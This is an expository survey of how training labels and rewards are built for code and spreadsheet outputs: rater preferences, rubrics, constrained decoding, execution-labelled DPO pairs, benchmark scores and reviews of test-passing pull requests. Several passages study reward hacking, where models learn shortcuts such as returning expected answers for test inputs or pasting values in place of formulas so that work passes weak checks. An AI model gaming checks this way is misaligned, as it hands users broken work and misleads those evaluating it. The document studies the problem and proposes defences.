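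Lv and colleagues treat 71.4%, the rate at which two experts agreed, as the practical limit for predicting the experts' choices. The limit may be higher because each recorded choice is the majority vote of three experts, which is less noisy than one expert's opinion. If experts disagreed equally often about every pair, a perfect predictor could reach about 92%. The limit would be 71% only if all the disagreement came from pairs that divide experts evenly. The learned rubrics may therefore have more room for improvement than Lv and colleagues suggest.

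These experts recorded only a winner, so the method gets more detail from votes without asking raters for more. But the method can't recover what raters never noticed. If people voting on workbooks ignore whether the profit updates when the price changes, a criterion that tests this won't help predict their choices. The rubric writer would then have little incentive to include that criterion, unless the judge model rewarded its inclusion.

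### When work passes the rubric but fails the client

A rubric can also omit something that matters to the person who asked for the work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including design, architecture and data analysis, which had taken people an average of 28.9 hours. In early trials, they wrote a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. This was especially true of design, where it is hard to specify in advance everything that makes work acceptable.

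The researchers switched to an overall judgement. Evaluators compared the agent's work with a professional's, decided whether a reasonable client would accept it, and explained their decision in writing. The researchers don't report how often the rubrics and overall judgements conflicted.

In the results Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that overall judgements are reliable. Even the best agent's work was acceptable in only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time.

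The finding probably applies less to a workbook's calculations than to its design. A rubric can specify what the profit should be after a price change, and meeting that criterion is valuable in itself. It is harder to list everything that could make a workbook confusing. A grader could use criteria to identify particular faults and an overall judgement to catch what the criteria omit. If the grader rejected a workbook that met every criterion, the written reason could become a new criterion.

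### What accepted code can show

Developers can also collect feedback without asking for ratings. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a code editor extension that shows two models' suggestions for continuing a programmer's code. Programmers press one key to insert the upper suggestion or another to insert the lower one, and their choice counts as a vote. They can also ignore both and keep typing.

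These votes come from people doing their own work in 103 programming languages, often with long files rather than short test problems. They also show how much preferences depend on the task. When Chi and colleagues compared work on websites and servers with work on algorithms, 31% of the win rates between models changed substantially, but only 7% did when they compared Python with other languages.

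But in three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected only 11,604 votes, from 1,642 people. An ignored suggestion may be wrong, or the programmer may have already known what to type. People were also less likely to accept either suggestion if they had to wait longer. The researchers showed both suggestions at the same time so that the faster model wouldn't have an advantage. An ordinary coding assistant shows only one, so a developer who trained a model on acceptances might reward speed as well as quality.

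Programmers in Chi and colleagues' study took a median of seven seconds to choose between two code suggestions. That may be long enough to see whether a suggestion fits the surrounding code, but it is rarely long enough to test it, so their choices mostly reflect first impressions. Chi and colleagues used these choices to rank models and didn't train a model on them.

What happens to the code later could be more informative. If a programmer edits a suggestion, the original and edited versions form a preference pair, much like a designer's revision, without any extra rating work. But the programmer may have edited it because they changed their mind about what the code should do, rather than because the suggestion was faulty. Code that stays in a project for months has probably been more useful than code that someone deleted within a minute. Acceptance doesn't always predict how useful code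 is, as Mozannar and colleagues found with the larger CodeLlama model. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring how long code lasts, but leave this to future work.

Even lasting use doesn't prove that an output is correct. A program can stay in use with a security hole that nobody has found. Someone may keep using Version Q for a year because the price never changes, and discover only after the first price cut that the profit figure was typed in rather than calculated.

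## Can automatic checks supply the labels?

By changing the price in Version Q, a program can detect in seconds that the profit figure doesn't respond, which a user may take a year to discover. Developers can therefore let an automatic check choose the winner of a preference pair, or use its result as a reward in reinforcement learning. The labels then no longer depend on what raters notice, but they can still be wrong if the check's author overlooked something. Structural requirements are the easiest to check, and developers can often enforce them without training the model.

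### Forcing a valid structure

A schema validator reads a finished output and reports where it breaks the schema. The developer can then discard the output, ask the model for another, or mark it as the loser of a pair. Constrained decoding prevents these errors by tracking, while the model writes, which tokens could still lead to a valid output and blocking the others.

Write $p(v)$ for the probability that the model gives token $v$ at some point in the output, and $A$ for the set of tokens that the schema allows there. Constrained decoding draws the next token from

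$$p_A(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A,$$

and gives every other token a probability of zero. Suppose a price field must contain a number. The model gives 60% to a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text, 30% to `50` and 10% to `45`. Blocking the quotation mark leaves 75% for `50` and 25% for `45`. The finished output always fits the rules that the software enforces, provided that the model doesn't hit its length limit first.

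Blocking tokens one at a time can also make the model write something it would otherwise rarely write. Suppose an invoice's status must be either "paid" or "part-refunded", but the customer has paid half. The model's most likely answer is "part-paid", so it begins with "part-" 90% of the time and "paid" 10% of the time, and the schema allows both beginnings. After "part-", it would continue with "paid" 99% of the time, but the schema permits only "refunded". The model therefore reports a refund in 90% of its outputs, compared with 0.9% without the constraint. If the developer instead let the model write freely and discarded invalid answers, about 92% of the remaining answers would say "paid". Those would also be wrong, because the schema has no correct option for this invoice.

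A valid structure doesn't ensure the right content. Suppose a user asks for sales by region, and the records show 120 for North and 80 for South. The schema requires three numeric fields.

| Output | Parses | Fits the schema | Figures are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"North": 120, "South": 80, "total": 200}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `{"North": 120, "South": 80, "total": 210}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"North": 120, "South": "80", "total": 200}` | Yes | No | Yes |
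| `{"North": 120, "South": 80, "total": 200` | No | No | Yes |

The validator rejects the last two outputs, which a person could read without trouble, and accepts the one with the wrong total. Training a model on pairs of valid and invalid outputs would not teach it to avoid errors like that total. Shen's table-cleaning model, for example, learned to write valid files but kept dropping rows.

Checking only that a program runs isn't much better. In one test reported in *SheetAlign*, a small model's programs for editing spreadsheets ran successfully on 97.1% of files but produced the right result on only 29.2%.

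### Building an execution-labelled pair

To check function, developers have to compare results with known answers. In an execution-labelled pair, the winner is the output that gave the right result when software ran it. For code, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect programming problems that come with unit tests.
2. Have the model write several programs for each problem.
3. Run every program on the tests.
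4. Pair a program that passed with one that failed, and train the model on the pairs with DPO.

A problem produces a pair only if the model both succeeds and fails at it. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one pass and one failure in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both a correct and an incorrect program is 99% for a problem that the model solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 5% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. With 100 attempts, the last figure rises to 63%. Pairs made from a model's own programs therefore come mostly from problems of medium difficulty, and problems the model never solves yield none.

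Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Optimise*, generated 100 programs for each of 384 training problems. They kept a problem only if at least two programs passed and one failed, which left 183 problems for the smallest of their four models and 261 for the largest. They also timed the programs, running each one at least 50 times until the measurements were stable. They then paired passing programs with failing ones and fast programs with slow ones. The models trained for 30 rounds, and choosing a new pair for each problem in every round gave better results than using the same pairs throughout.

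DPO increased the share of correct programs on both benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning on the passing programs helped only slightly or not at all. The models trained to write faster code cut running times by up to 6% on problems like those in training and up to 3% on others. The best DPO models also wrote programs up to 48% shorter, although Gee and colleagues had not selected for length.

Part of that reduction came from leaving out comments and example tests. Gee and colleagues count this as a saving but acknowledge that programmers generally consider including tests good practice. The checks measured only correctness and speed, so the labels didn't favor code that included comments or example tests.

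### What the pairs added

In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a simpler version of the procedure. They collected problems from programming-contest websites, had a model write eight programs for each, and randomly chose one passing and one failing program, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the passing programs alone. The table shows the share of HumanEval's 164 problems that each model solved.

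| Model | Before training | Supervised, winners only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 82.9% | 79.3% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 76.8% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 7B | 39.0% | 36.0% | 42.7% |

The largest gain, 4.9 percentage points, amounts to eight more problems solved, and the smallest to three. But DPO improved all three models on all four benchmarks in the study, so the gains are unlikely to be all luck. In Miao and colleagues' figures, supervised fine-tuning improved results in only one of 12 comparisons and worsened them in nine, although they write that it helped, but less than DPO. The winners were programs that the model could already write, so imitating them taught it little, and the new information was in the failed programs.

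Which model wrote the programs also mattered. DeepSeek-Coder got worse on three of the four benchmarks when Miao and colleagues trained it on pairs written by CodeQwen. CodeQwen improved when trained on DeepSeek-Coder's pairs, but by less than with its own. A model may learn little from being trained to avoid mistakes it wouldn't have made.

Labels from running tests did not clearly beat a language model's judgements. CodeLlama-Instruct gained 3.7 points from the test-based pairs built by Miao and colleagues. It gained 4.4 points on HumanEval when Weyssow and colleagues trained it on GPT-3.5's ratings of code quality, even though GPT-3.5 was poor at recognising correct programs. Weyssow and colleagues had about three times as many pairs, and the two teams may have tested the model differently. Even so, some of the gain in each study could come from something other than information about correctness,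 such as learning to write a clean program with no surrounding text.

Tests can also provide a reward for reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that gave a program +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing one, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. They object that it treats a program with one syntax error the same as one with dozens. DPO requires only a label for which of two programs is better, and it can give two wrong programs different scores. In one of their examples, the scores differ by 1.05, while the earlier scheme scores both programs equally. But a difference in score need not reflect a difference in quality, and their two examples are too few to show that it usually does.

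### Database queries

Developers can label database queries in the same way, by running two queries and comparing the tables they return with the right answer. Suppose the question is which customers spent more than $100 in 2025, and one query omits the year filter. If the test database contains only orders from 2025, both queries return the same customers and both pass. After someone adds a large 2024 order from a customer not in those results, the faulty query returns that customer too and fails.

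Queries for the same question often differ by a single condition, and DPO can make the preferred output less likely when the two outputs are nearly identical. Including the model's written reasoning in each answer might help. DPO's score is a sum over all tokens in an answer, so training would then favour the reasoning that identified the year as 2025, not just the condition in the query. But the check doesn't examine the reasoning, so a model could also learn bad reasoning that happened to precede a correct query.

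### Rerunning a solution on changed files

*SPREADSHEETBENCH* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest equivalent to a set of unit tests for workbooks. Its 912 questions come from Excel forums, each with a user's spreadsheet and a known solution. Annotators altered the data in most spreadsheets twice, concentrating on cases that often cause trouble, such as a cell that should contain zero but is empty. They applied the known solution to each version to get the right answers. A model is given one version and writes a program to edit it, and the benchmark runs that program on every version.

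Suppose there are $N$ questions, and the model's program for question $i$ gives the right answer on $c_i$ of $n_i$ files. The two scores are

$$S_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{n_i}, \qquad S_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i = n_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[c_i = n_i]$ is 1 if the program is right on every file and 0 otherwise. In 2024, GPT-4o had a soft score of 18.4% and a hard score of 15.0%. Four Excel experts, who tried 50 of the questions, scored 71.3% and 62.0%. Their solutions also sometimes failed when the values changed.

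In the pricing example, this test catches one way of making Version Q but misses another. Suppose the user supplies a workbook with the four inputs and asks the model to fill in the profit. The table shows three programs the model might write.

| What the program puts in the profit cell | File with a price of $50 | File with a price of $45 | Finished workbook when the user changes the price |
|---|---|---|---|
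| The formula `=B2*B3*B4-B5` | Passes | Passes | Updates |
| A profit that the program has calculated | Passes | Passes | Doesn't update |
| The number 2500 | Passes | Fails | Doesn't update |

The second program reads the new price each time it runs, so it writes −1,750 into the second file and passes. But the user receives only the workbook, which contains a typed number. Ma and colleagues compare only the resulting values, so their test can't distinguish the first program from the second. A check can do that only by changing the price in the finished workbook and recalculating it. This matters in practice because agents do calculate values elsewhere and paste them in, as *MBABench* found.

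### Reinforcement learning on workbook checks

*Spreadsheet-RL* describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned by editing workbooks in Excel. Its roughly 5,900 training tasks came from an Excel forum. For each task, the reward was 1 if the cells in a specified area matched a reference workbook after recalculation, and 0 otherwise. The model's score on SpreadsheetBench rose from 12.0% to 23.4%, but most of the gain came before training.

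The researchers first gave the model spreadsheet-specific instructions to inspect the relevant cells, make the smallest necessary edit and verify the result. This raised the score to 15.6%. They then added tools for common jobs, such as filling a range with a formula or deleting rows, so the model no longer had to write Python code for them. This raised the score to 19.3%. Reinforcement learning added the last 4.1 points, or 36% of the total gain. It also reduced the average number of steps per task from about 20 to 11.

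*SheetAlign* starts from the same Qwen model and relies even more on the interface. Before writing any code, the model outputs a plan that lists which cells it will change, where the data comes from and what the edit should do. Software then gives the model the relevant part of the workbook and instructions for the functions it needs. If the program fails, the model can try to repair it up to twice. The table compares average scores on SpreadsheetBench.

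| Stage | Spreadsheet-RL | SheetAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| With the new interface and tools | 19.3% | 29.2% |
| After training | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Choosing among four attempts | – | 32.8% |

The untrained model with SheetAlign's interface did better than the trained model in Spreadsheet-RL. Training the model with that interface added only 1.2 points. Training with an all-or-nothing reward like Spreadsheet-RL's gave a score of 29.1%, no better than without training. On a second set of 1,660 tasks from fields such as finance and human resources, the same reward lowered the score from 24.9% to 22.3%. The model in Spreadsheet-RL may therefore have learned, in part, to cope with a less helpful interface.

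An all-or-nothing reward also provides little information about hard tasks. Both projects use GRPO, which gives each attempt in a group the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets a value of about +1.7 and the others get −0.6. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, 81% of groups consist only of failures.

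SheetAlign therefore gives partial credit. Its reward for getting the workbook right is

$$R = 0.75\,F_1 + 0.25\,H.$$

Here $H$ is 1 if the whole task is correct and 0 otherwise. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the program's edits that are correct, and recall, the share of required edits that it made correctly. Suppose a task requires changes to ten cells. A program that changes ten cells and gets eight right has a precision and recall of 0.8, and receives a reward of 0.60. A program that changes only four cells, all correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, and receives 0.43. An all-or-nothing reward would give both programs zero.

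With this reward, the researchers trained one copy of the model to write programs and another to review them. Together, the two copies reached the 30.4% in the table. The improvement is small, but each copy trained on only 160 prompts in the final stage (40 updates with four prompts each). The experiment doesn't show how much partial credit would help with longer training or a larger model.

### How current systems score

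In 2026, several systems reached the level of the human experts on SpreadsheetBench, who averaged 71.3%. Google reported 70.48% for Gemini in Google Sheets. In June, the spreadsheet agent in the Chinese office suite WPS scored 73.46%. 齐鲁壹点's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单，首次超越人类专家水平* (2026), a news report, describes this as the first score above human experts. The experts' average comes from only 50 questions, so their true average could be about 11 points higher or lower. They also had to write formulas or code for all their answers within a day.

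*SpreadsheetBench 2*, released in 2026, is much harder. Its 321 tasks involve business workbooks with an average of 12 sheets and nearly 600 cells to change. In the debugging tasks, the model has to find the errors as well as fix them. *SpreadsheetBench*, the website of Ma, Zhang and colleagues, lists results from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first at 34.89%. The WPS agent took the lead in September with 50.86%, according to *从表格到教育医疗，国产垂类AI正跑赢国际大厂？* (张, 2026). The models it overtook, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were no longer new, so the ranking probably understates what the best current models could do. The ranking also doesn't show whether WPS trained its agent on automatic checks.

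For Claude Opus 4.6, individual cells were much more often right than whole workbooks:

| Type of task | Required cells that were right | Tasks with every cell right |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Building a financial model | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 50.4% | 12.0% |

A financial-modelling task requires changes to 1,165 cells on average. If each cell had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the model would almost never complete a whole task, yet it completed 34% of tasks. Its errors must therefore cluster in some workbooks and leave others perfect, perhaps because one wrong formula spoils every cell that depends on it. If so, partial credit based on the number of correct cells would depend heavily on how many cells a single mistake affects.

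Exact matching also penalises harmless additions. A task counts as correct only if the model leaves all the other cells unchanged, so adding a useful note beside an assumption would apparently fail the whole task. That is reasonable for a user who wants nothing else touched, but as a training reward for every workbook, it would discourage the notes that make Version Q easier to understand. Cell matching can also miss Version Q's real fault. The cell-level score compares calculated values with a reference file, so a typed 2,500 would match a formula that returns 2,500.

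### Wrong programs that pass

Some wrong programs pass weak tests. Miao and colleagues also scored their models on HumanEval+, which has dozens of times more tests for the same 164 problems. Before training, CodeQwen passed the original tests on 136 problems but the larger set on only 127, so about 7% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. For CodeLlama, the figure was about 17%. DPO hardly changed these rates, and both models solved more problems on the larger set too. These results give no sign that the models had learned to pass tests without writing better programs.

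If the tests are correct but weak, the loser of an execution-labelled pair is always faulty, because it failed a test, but the winner may be faulty too. In that case, DPO pushes the model towards a fault that the tests miss, such as computing the median correctly only for lists of odd length. A test with a wrong expected answer does more harm, because it can make a correct program lose to a faulty one.

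The ideal training formula from the first section shows what happens when a developer rewards programs for passing tests. Suppose that 30% of a model's programs are correct, 3% are wrong but pass, and 67% fail. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of each passing program relative to each failing one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Almost every program then passes, and the share of correct programs rises from 30% to 91%. But the share of wrong programs that pass also rises, from 3% to 9%, because they earn the same reward as correct ones. The tests used for training can detect almost none of the remaining errors, since nearly all of them are in programs that pass.

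In this calculation, the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the two kinds of passing program in their original ratio of ten to one. SheetAlign and many other projects train without this penalty. The ratio can then shift, because the reward is the same for a correct program as for one that merely passes. If a shortcut is easier to produce reliably, such as returning the expected answers for the inputs in the tests, training may make it more common. More thorough tests help, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Developers can also keep some tests out of training and check whether scores on the two sets diverge, or change the values in the test files often enough that memorised answers stop working.

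Reference workbooks also contain errors. In Spreadsheet-RL, coding agents built the references by reading the forum discussion and carrying out the suggested solution in Excel. Automatic rules then removed workbooks with error messages, but a workbook with a plausible wrong total would pass. A model that calculated the right total would then receive a reward of zero. Experts made the references for SpreadsheetBench 2, and two other experts solved each task independently to confirm that it had only one answer. The benchmark took more than 1,500 hours of expert work, or nearly five hours per task. At that rate, the 5,900 training tasks in Spreadsheet-RL would have taken about 28,000 hours.

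### Requests with no single right answer

The tasks in these projects are also unusually easy to check. Ma and colleagues kept only solved, testable forum questions and added to the instructions the exact cells where the answer should go. SpreadsheetBench 2 accepts only tasks with a unique answer, except for its 24 chart tasks. For those, a model judges an image of the chart against a list of criteria, because charts vary too much for fixed rules. A request for a new budget or hiring tracker has many good answers with different layouts, so no single reference workbook could match them all.

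One alternative is to compare a model's own attempts. SheetAlign generates four programs for each task, runs them and chooses a workbook that at least two of them produced. This raised its score on SpreadsheetBench from 30.4% to 32.8% without using a reference answer. At least one of the four attempts was right in 39.7% of cases, so this method missed some correct answers. Attempts can also agree on a mistake, and a developer who used agreement to label preference pairs would then reinforce it. For open-ended requests, two good workbooks might never match exactly.

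Other checks test a relationship that should hold whatever the layout. The regional figures should add up to the total, no cell should show an error message, and the profit should change when the price does. The profit check is enough to label Version P as the winner over Version Q without anyone calculating the right profit. But software first has to find the price and profit cells, and the check would also pass a formula that omits the $40,000 in fixed costs.

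## What is left for human judgement once outputs are checked automatically?

Software can test only what someone has specified, but people who maintain a program or depend on a workbook often expect more. Researchers have tried to find out how much more by asking reviewers whether they would accept work that had already passed its tests.

### Code that passed its tests

*Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR staff, not the projects' maintainers, reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests (proposed code changes). Four had passed every test written by the original developers, but none was ready to merge.

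All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other problems, such as verbose or brittle code. One did not correctly implement the main function, even though it had passed the tests. The reviewers guessed that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task.

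METR then ran a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change.

The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' passing pull requests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Before the adjustment, they accepted about a third of the models' passing pull requests. With only 47 human changes, the 68% could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted rate between 43% and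 63%.

The maintainers gave three kinds of reason for rejecting a change: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the original problem. So the tests had missed some functional faults as well as departures from the projects' conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

These rejections don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the models look better.

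The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the company Cognition released a benchmark in June 2026 that scores code against merge criteria written by more than 20 maintainers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest subset. That subset is deliberately difficult, so the figure isn't comparable with METR's. Stronger models have also appeared since.

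Developers can turn some of the maintainers' objections into checks. A program can find formatting errors, and Zhong and colleagues wrote checks for 30 instructions about coding style. It is harder to write a check for whether documentation would help a newcomer or whether a function is needlessly complicated.

### Workbooks with the right numbers

*MBABench*, earlier called WorkstreamBench, tests for similar problems in finance workbooks. Its tasks come from financial modelling competitions and a training course. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, compares each workbook with a reference solution and grades it on accuracy, formulas and format. It identifies the cells at fault and explains the problem for every failed criterion.

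In one workbook, an agent had to add up four quarters of results but chose a range off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the total still came out as expected. In another, the agent pasted in more than 1,000 rows of correct results from a trading simulation without any formulas. A check that compared values with the reference would have passed both workbooks, but the judge caught both problems.

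A better automatic check might also have caught them by changing the inputs and recalculating. Other criteria depend on how people will use the workbook. A formula that converts dollars to euros should lock its reference to the exchange rate if someone will copy it down a column, but the lock doesn't matter if the formula will stay where it is. A single long formula may calculate a company's expenses correctly but take a busy manager too long to follow. Two workbooks can present the same calculation in different but equally sensible orders, so a check against a fixed template would penalise one of them.

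The automatic judge agreed with experts on 92% of 408 verdicts. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passes and failures, was 88%. Two people with MBAs and three finance professionals spent more than 700 hours refining the criteria, planting errors in workbooks to test the judge, and marking workbooks themselves. Automatic grading still relied on human judgement, but the experts used much of it to define and test the criteria rather than to choose between outputs.

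The best agents scored 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks and 72.6 on medium-hard ones. These totals depend on weights chosen by the researchers, who acknowledge that any such choice is subjective.

### Combining checks with preferences

Let $r(x,y)$ be a reward model's score for workbook $y$, based on people's choices, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the workbook passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. One way to combine them is a weighted sum, in which failing the check costs $k$ points:

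$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,\big[1 - c(x,y)\big].$$

In the pricing example, the check lowers the price, recalculates the workbook and looks for a change in profit. P passes and Q fails. As before, 57% of raters prefer Q, so Q's preference score is 0.28 points higher. With a penalty of 1.0, its total is 0.72 points lower than P's. If the starting model writes both equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training gives

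$$\frac{\pi(Q\mid x)}{\pi(P\mid x)} = e^{(0.28 - 1.0)/0.1} \approx 0.0008.$$

Q falls from about 94% of these outputs to less than 0.1%.

A penalty this large acts almost like a gate that admits only outputs that pass the automatic checks. But the penalty can fail if raters like the broken workbook enough. The table shows Q's share after training with different penalties.

| Penalty for failing the check | 57% of raters prefer Q | 80% of raters prefer Q |
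|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 69% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.08% | 98% |
| 2.0 | Under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| Strict gate | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty of 1.0, Q stays ahead whenever more than 73% of raters prefer it. A strict gate avoids this problem by giving failing outputs no probability at all:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;c(x,y)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_c(x)},$$

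where $Z_c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Developers can approximate this by discarding every output that fails and using preferences only to choose among the rest.

Preferences still have a large effect when outputs must pass a gate. In the earlier example where raters valued only presentation, training on their preferences alone left half of the workbooks without a working formula. With a strict gate, every workbook had one and 94% were still polished. Raters can then judge what they see without inspecting every cell.

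DPO trains on labelled pairs rather than scores, so a developer can use human preference as a tie-breaker. If only one output in a pair passes the automatic check, that output is preferred, and if both pass, a rater chooses. Suppose workbook P passes the check, workbook Q fails it but has more attractive colours, and workbook R combines P's formula with Q's colours. Raters who like colour would rank R above P, but the check would place both above Q, however much the raters liked Q.

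This method also saves raters' time. If 60% of a model's workbooks pass the check and the developer pairs them at random, one workbook passes and the other fails in 48% of pairs, so raters don't need to judge those. Raters compare the 36% of pairs in which both pass, and the developer can discard the 16% in which both fail. But DPO gives a choice between two working formulas the same initial weight as a choice between a working and a broken one. A developer who considers function more important has to give the second kind of pair more weight.

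### When the check is wrong or nothing passes

If an automatic check is wrong, a strict gate can discard a good output even when every rater prefers it. Suppose the check expects the profit in cell B6, but a workbook shows it on a separate summary sheet. The gate would reject the workbook, and the model would learn to avoid summary sheets. If the check and the ratings were combined in a weighted sum instead, enough raters could outweigh the mistake.

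Tests for code can be too narrow in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to validate one specific change in a pull request, so those tests may reject other valid solutions. METR's maintainers reviewed pull requests that had failed the tests and found valid solutions for one of 27 problems. The sample was small and not random, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

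A check can also make the opposite mistake and pass a faulty output. One that tests only whether profit changes would pass a polished workbook whose formula leaves out the fixed costs. If 57% of raters prefer this workbook to P, training makes it about 17 times as common as P. So raters still need to look for functional faults, unless someone writes a check for the correct profit.

Gates also leave GRPO without a training signal when every attempt at a task fails, and adding checks to the gate makes this more likely. If a model's workbooks pass each of five independent checks 70% of the time, 17% pass all five, and every attempt in a group of eight fails 23% of the time. With ten such checks, 2.8% pass all ten, and every attempt fails in 80% of groups.

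Developers could give partial credit for each check passed until the model starts to pass them all. They could also let raters choose among failed outputs, but this would reward a broken workbook for looking better than the others. Either approach provides more training signal but weakens the gate's protection.

### Execution first, style second

In *Formula SPIN*, Xie (2026) tested the tie-breaking approach on spreadsheet formulas. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B learned to write formulas that answer questions about a table, such as "What were the highest fourth-quarter sales of a premium product?" The dataset has about 70,800 questions, each with a reference formula.

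Xie first trained the model on the reference formulas, then used it to generate an alternative formula for each question, making preference pairs for a DPO baseline. Xie ran both formulas and preferred the reference if their results differed. If the results matched, GPT-4.1 chose the better formula by how concise, readable, idiomatic and efficient it was. The reference won 71.2% of the pairs, and the model's own formula won the rest.

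GPT-4.1 may have preferred the model's formula to the reference in most of the pairs it judged. In Xie's first batch of generated formulas for a related method, 71.4% were identical to the reference, 12.5% differed but gave the same result, and 16.1% gave a different result or an error. If the DPO pairs had the same mix without the identical formulas, execution would have decided about 56% of them. GPT-4.1 would have decided the other 44%, choosing the model's formula about two-thirds of the time. This is plausible because Xie found that about 18% of 500 reference formulas could have been more concise or idiomatic.

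Xie's own method doesn't use GPT-4.1. In each of four rounds, the model generates new formulas, and training favours the reference over them with a loss much like DPO's. For a generated formula $f'$ and reference $f$, the loss is

$$-\,w(f')\,\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,f) - s_\theta(x,f')\big),$$

where $s_\theta$ is the DPO score measured against the previous round's model. The weight $w$ is 1 if $f'$ gives a wrong result and 0 if it is identical to the reference or fails to run. If it gives the right result in a different form, the weight is between 0 and 0.25.

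The small weight addresses a conflict in the data. The reference may be `SUM(A1:A5)` for one question and `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` for another. If training penalised every difference equally, it would push each form up on one question and down on the other. The table compares the methods on new questions.

| Training | Identical to the reference | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 68.2% | 81.1% |
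| Supervised, then DPO | 72.2% | 84.5% |
| Self-play, all differences penalised equally | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| Xie's method, one round | 70.1% | 82.5% |
| Xie's method, two rounds | 72.5% | 84.7% |
| Xie's method, four rounds | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Xie concludes that feedback from execution is better than preferences from another language model. But the DPO baseline also used execution, and Xie's method was behind it after one round and about level after two. The method's final lead of 2.6 points may come from generating new formulas in each round, so a fairer test would also give DPO new pairs in each round.

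The weight on style mattered much more for matching the reference than for getting the right result. When Xie set it to zero, exact matches fell from 74.9% to 70.1%, but correct results fell only from 87.1% to 86.9%. A fixed weight of 0.10 gave 72.3% exact matches and 85.4% correct results. Xie attributes the higher original scores to a weight that rises as the model makes fewer errors. But by Xie's figures for the generated formulas, that weight would have risen only from about 0.13 to 0.14, so it is unclear why it did so much better than 0.10.

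Two formulas that give the same result on one table may also give different results when the table changes. If someone types a word into A3, `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` returns an error, while `SUM(A1:A5)` ignores the word and adds the other cells. If someone inserts a row in the middle, `SUM` includes it and the longer formula doesn't. Raters who prefer the more idiomatic formula can therefore be choosing a functional advantage that Xie's check doesn't measure. Running both formulas on altered tables would automatically check part of what those raters are judging.

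### Rewards for slides, documents and spreadsheets

Developers who train models to make office files also have to combine checks with judgements of quality, and most of the published examples concern slides. *CogEvol* (2026), a project on generating teaching materials, uses a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{slide}} = 0.6\,V + 0.4\,U.$$

Here $V$ is a model's score from 0 to 5 for the content of the rendered slide, and $U$ is a score on the same scale from fixed rules. A slide that scores 5 for content and 2 on the rules gets the same total, 3.8, as one that scores 3 and 5. For interactive web pages, the project's interactivity score also includes a gate. A judge model checks the page's code for the requested control instead of relying on the language model's description of what it built.

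*Learning to Present* (2026) also adds weighted scores together. Successful rendering and valid code have a weight of 2.0, and the design quality of the code has a weight of 1.5. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) uses only fixed rules. Its reward is the unweighted average of five measurements of the rendered slide: its proportions, empty space, overlapping elements, visual balance and font readability. The researchers chose rules because they consider learned judges unstable. The rules still contain human judgements, because someone had to decide in advance what counts as good balance or enough empty space.

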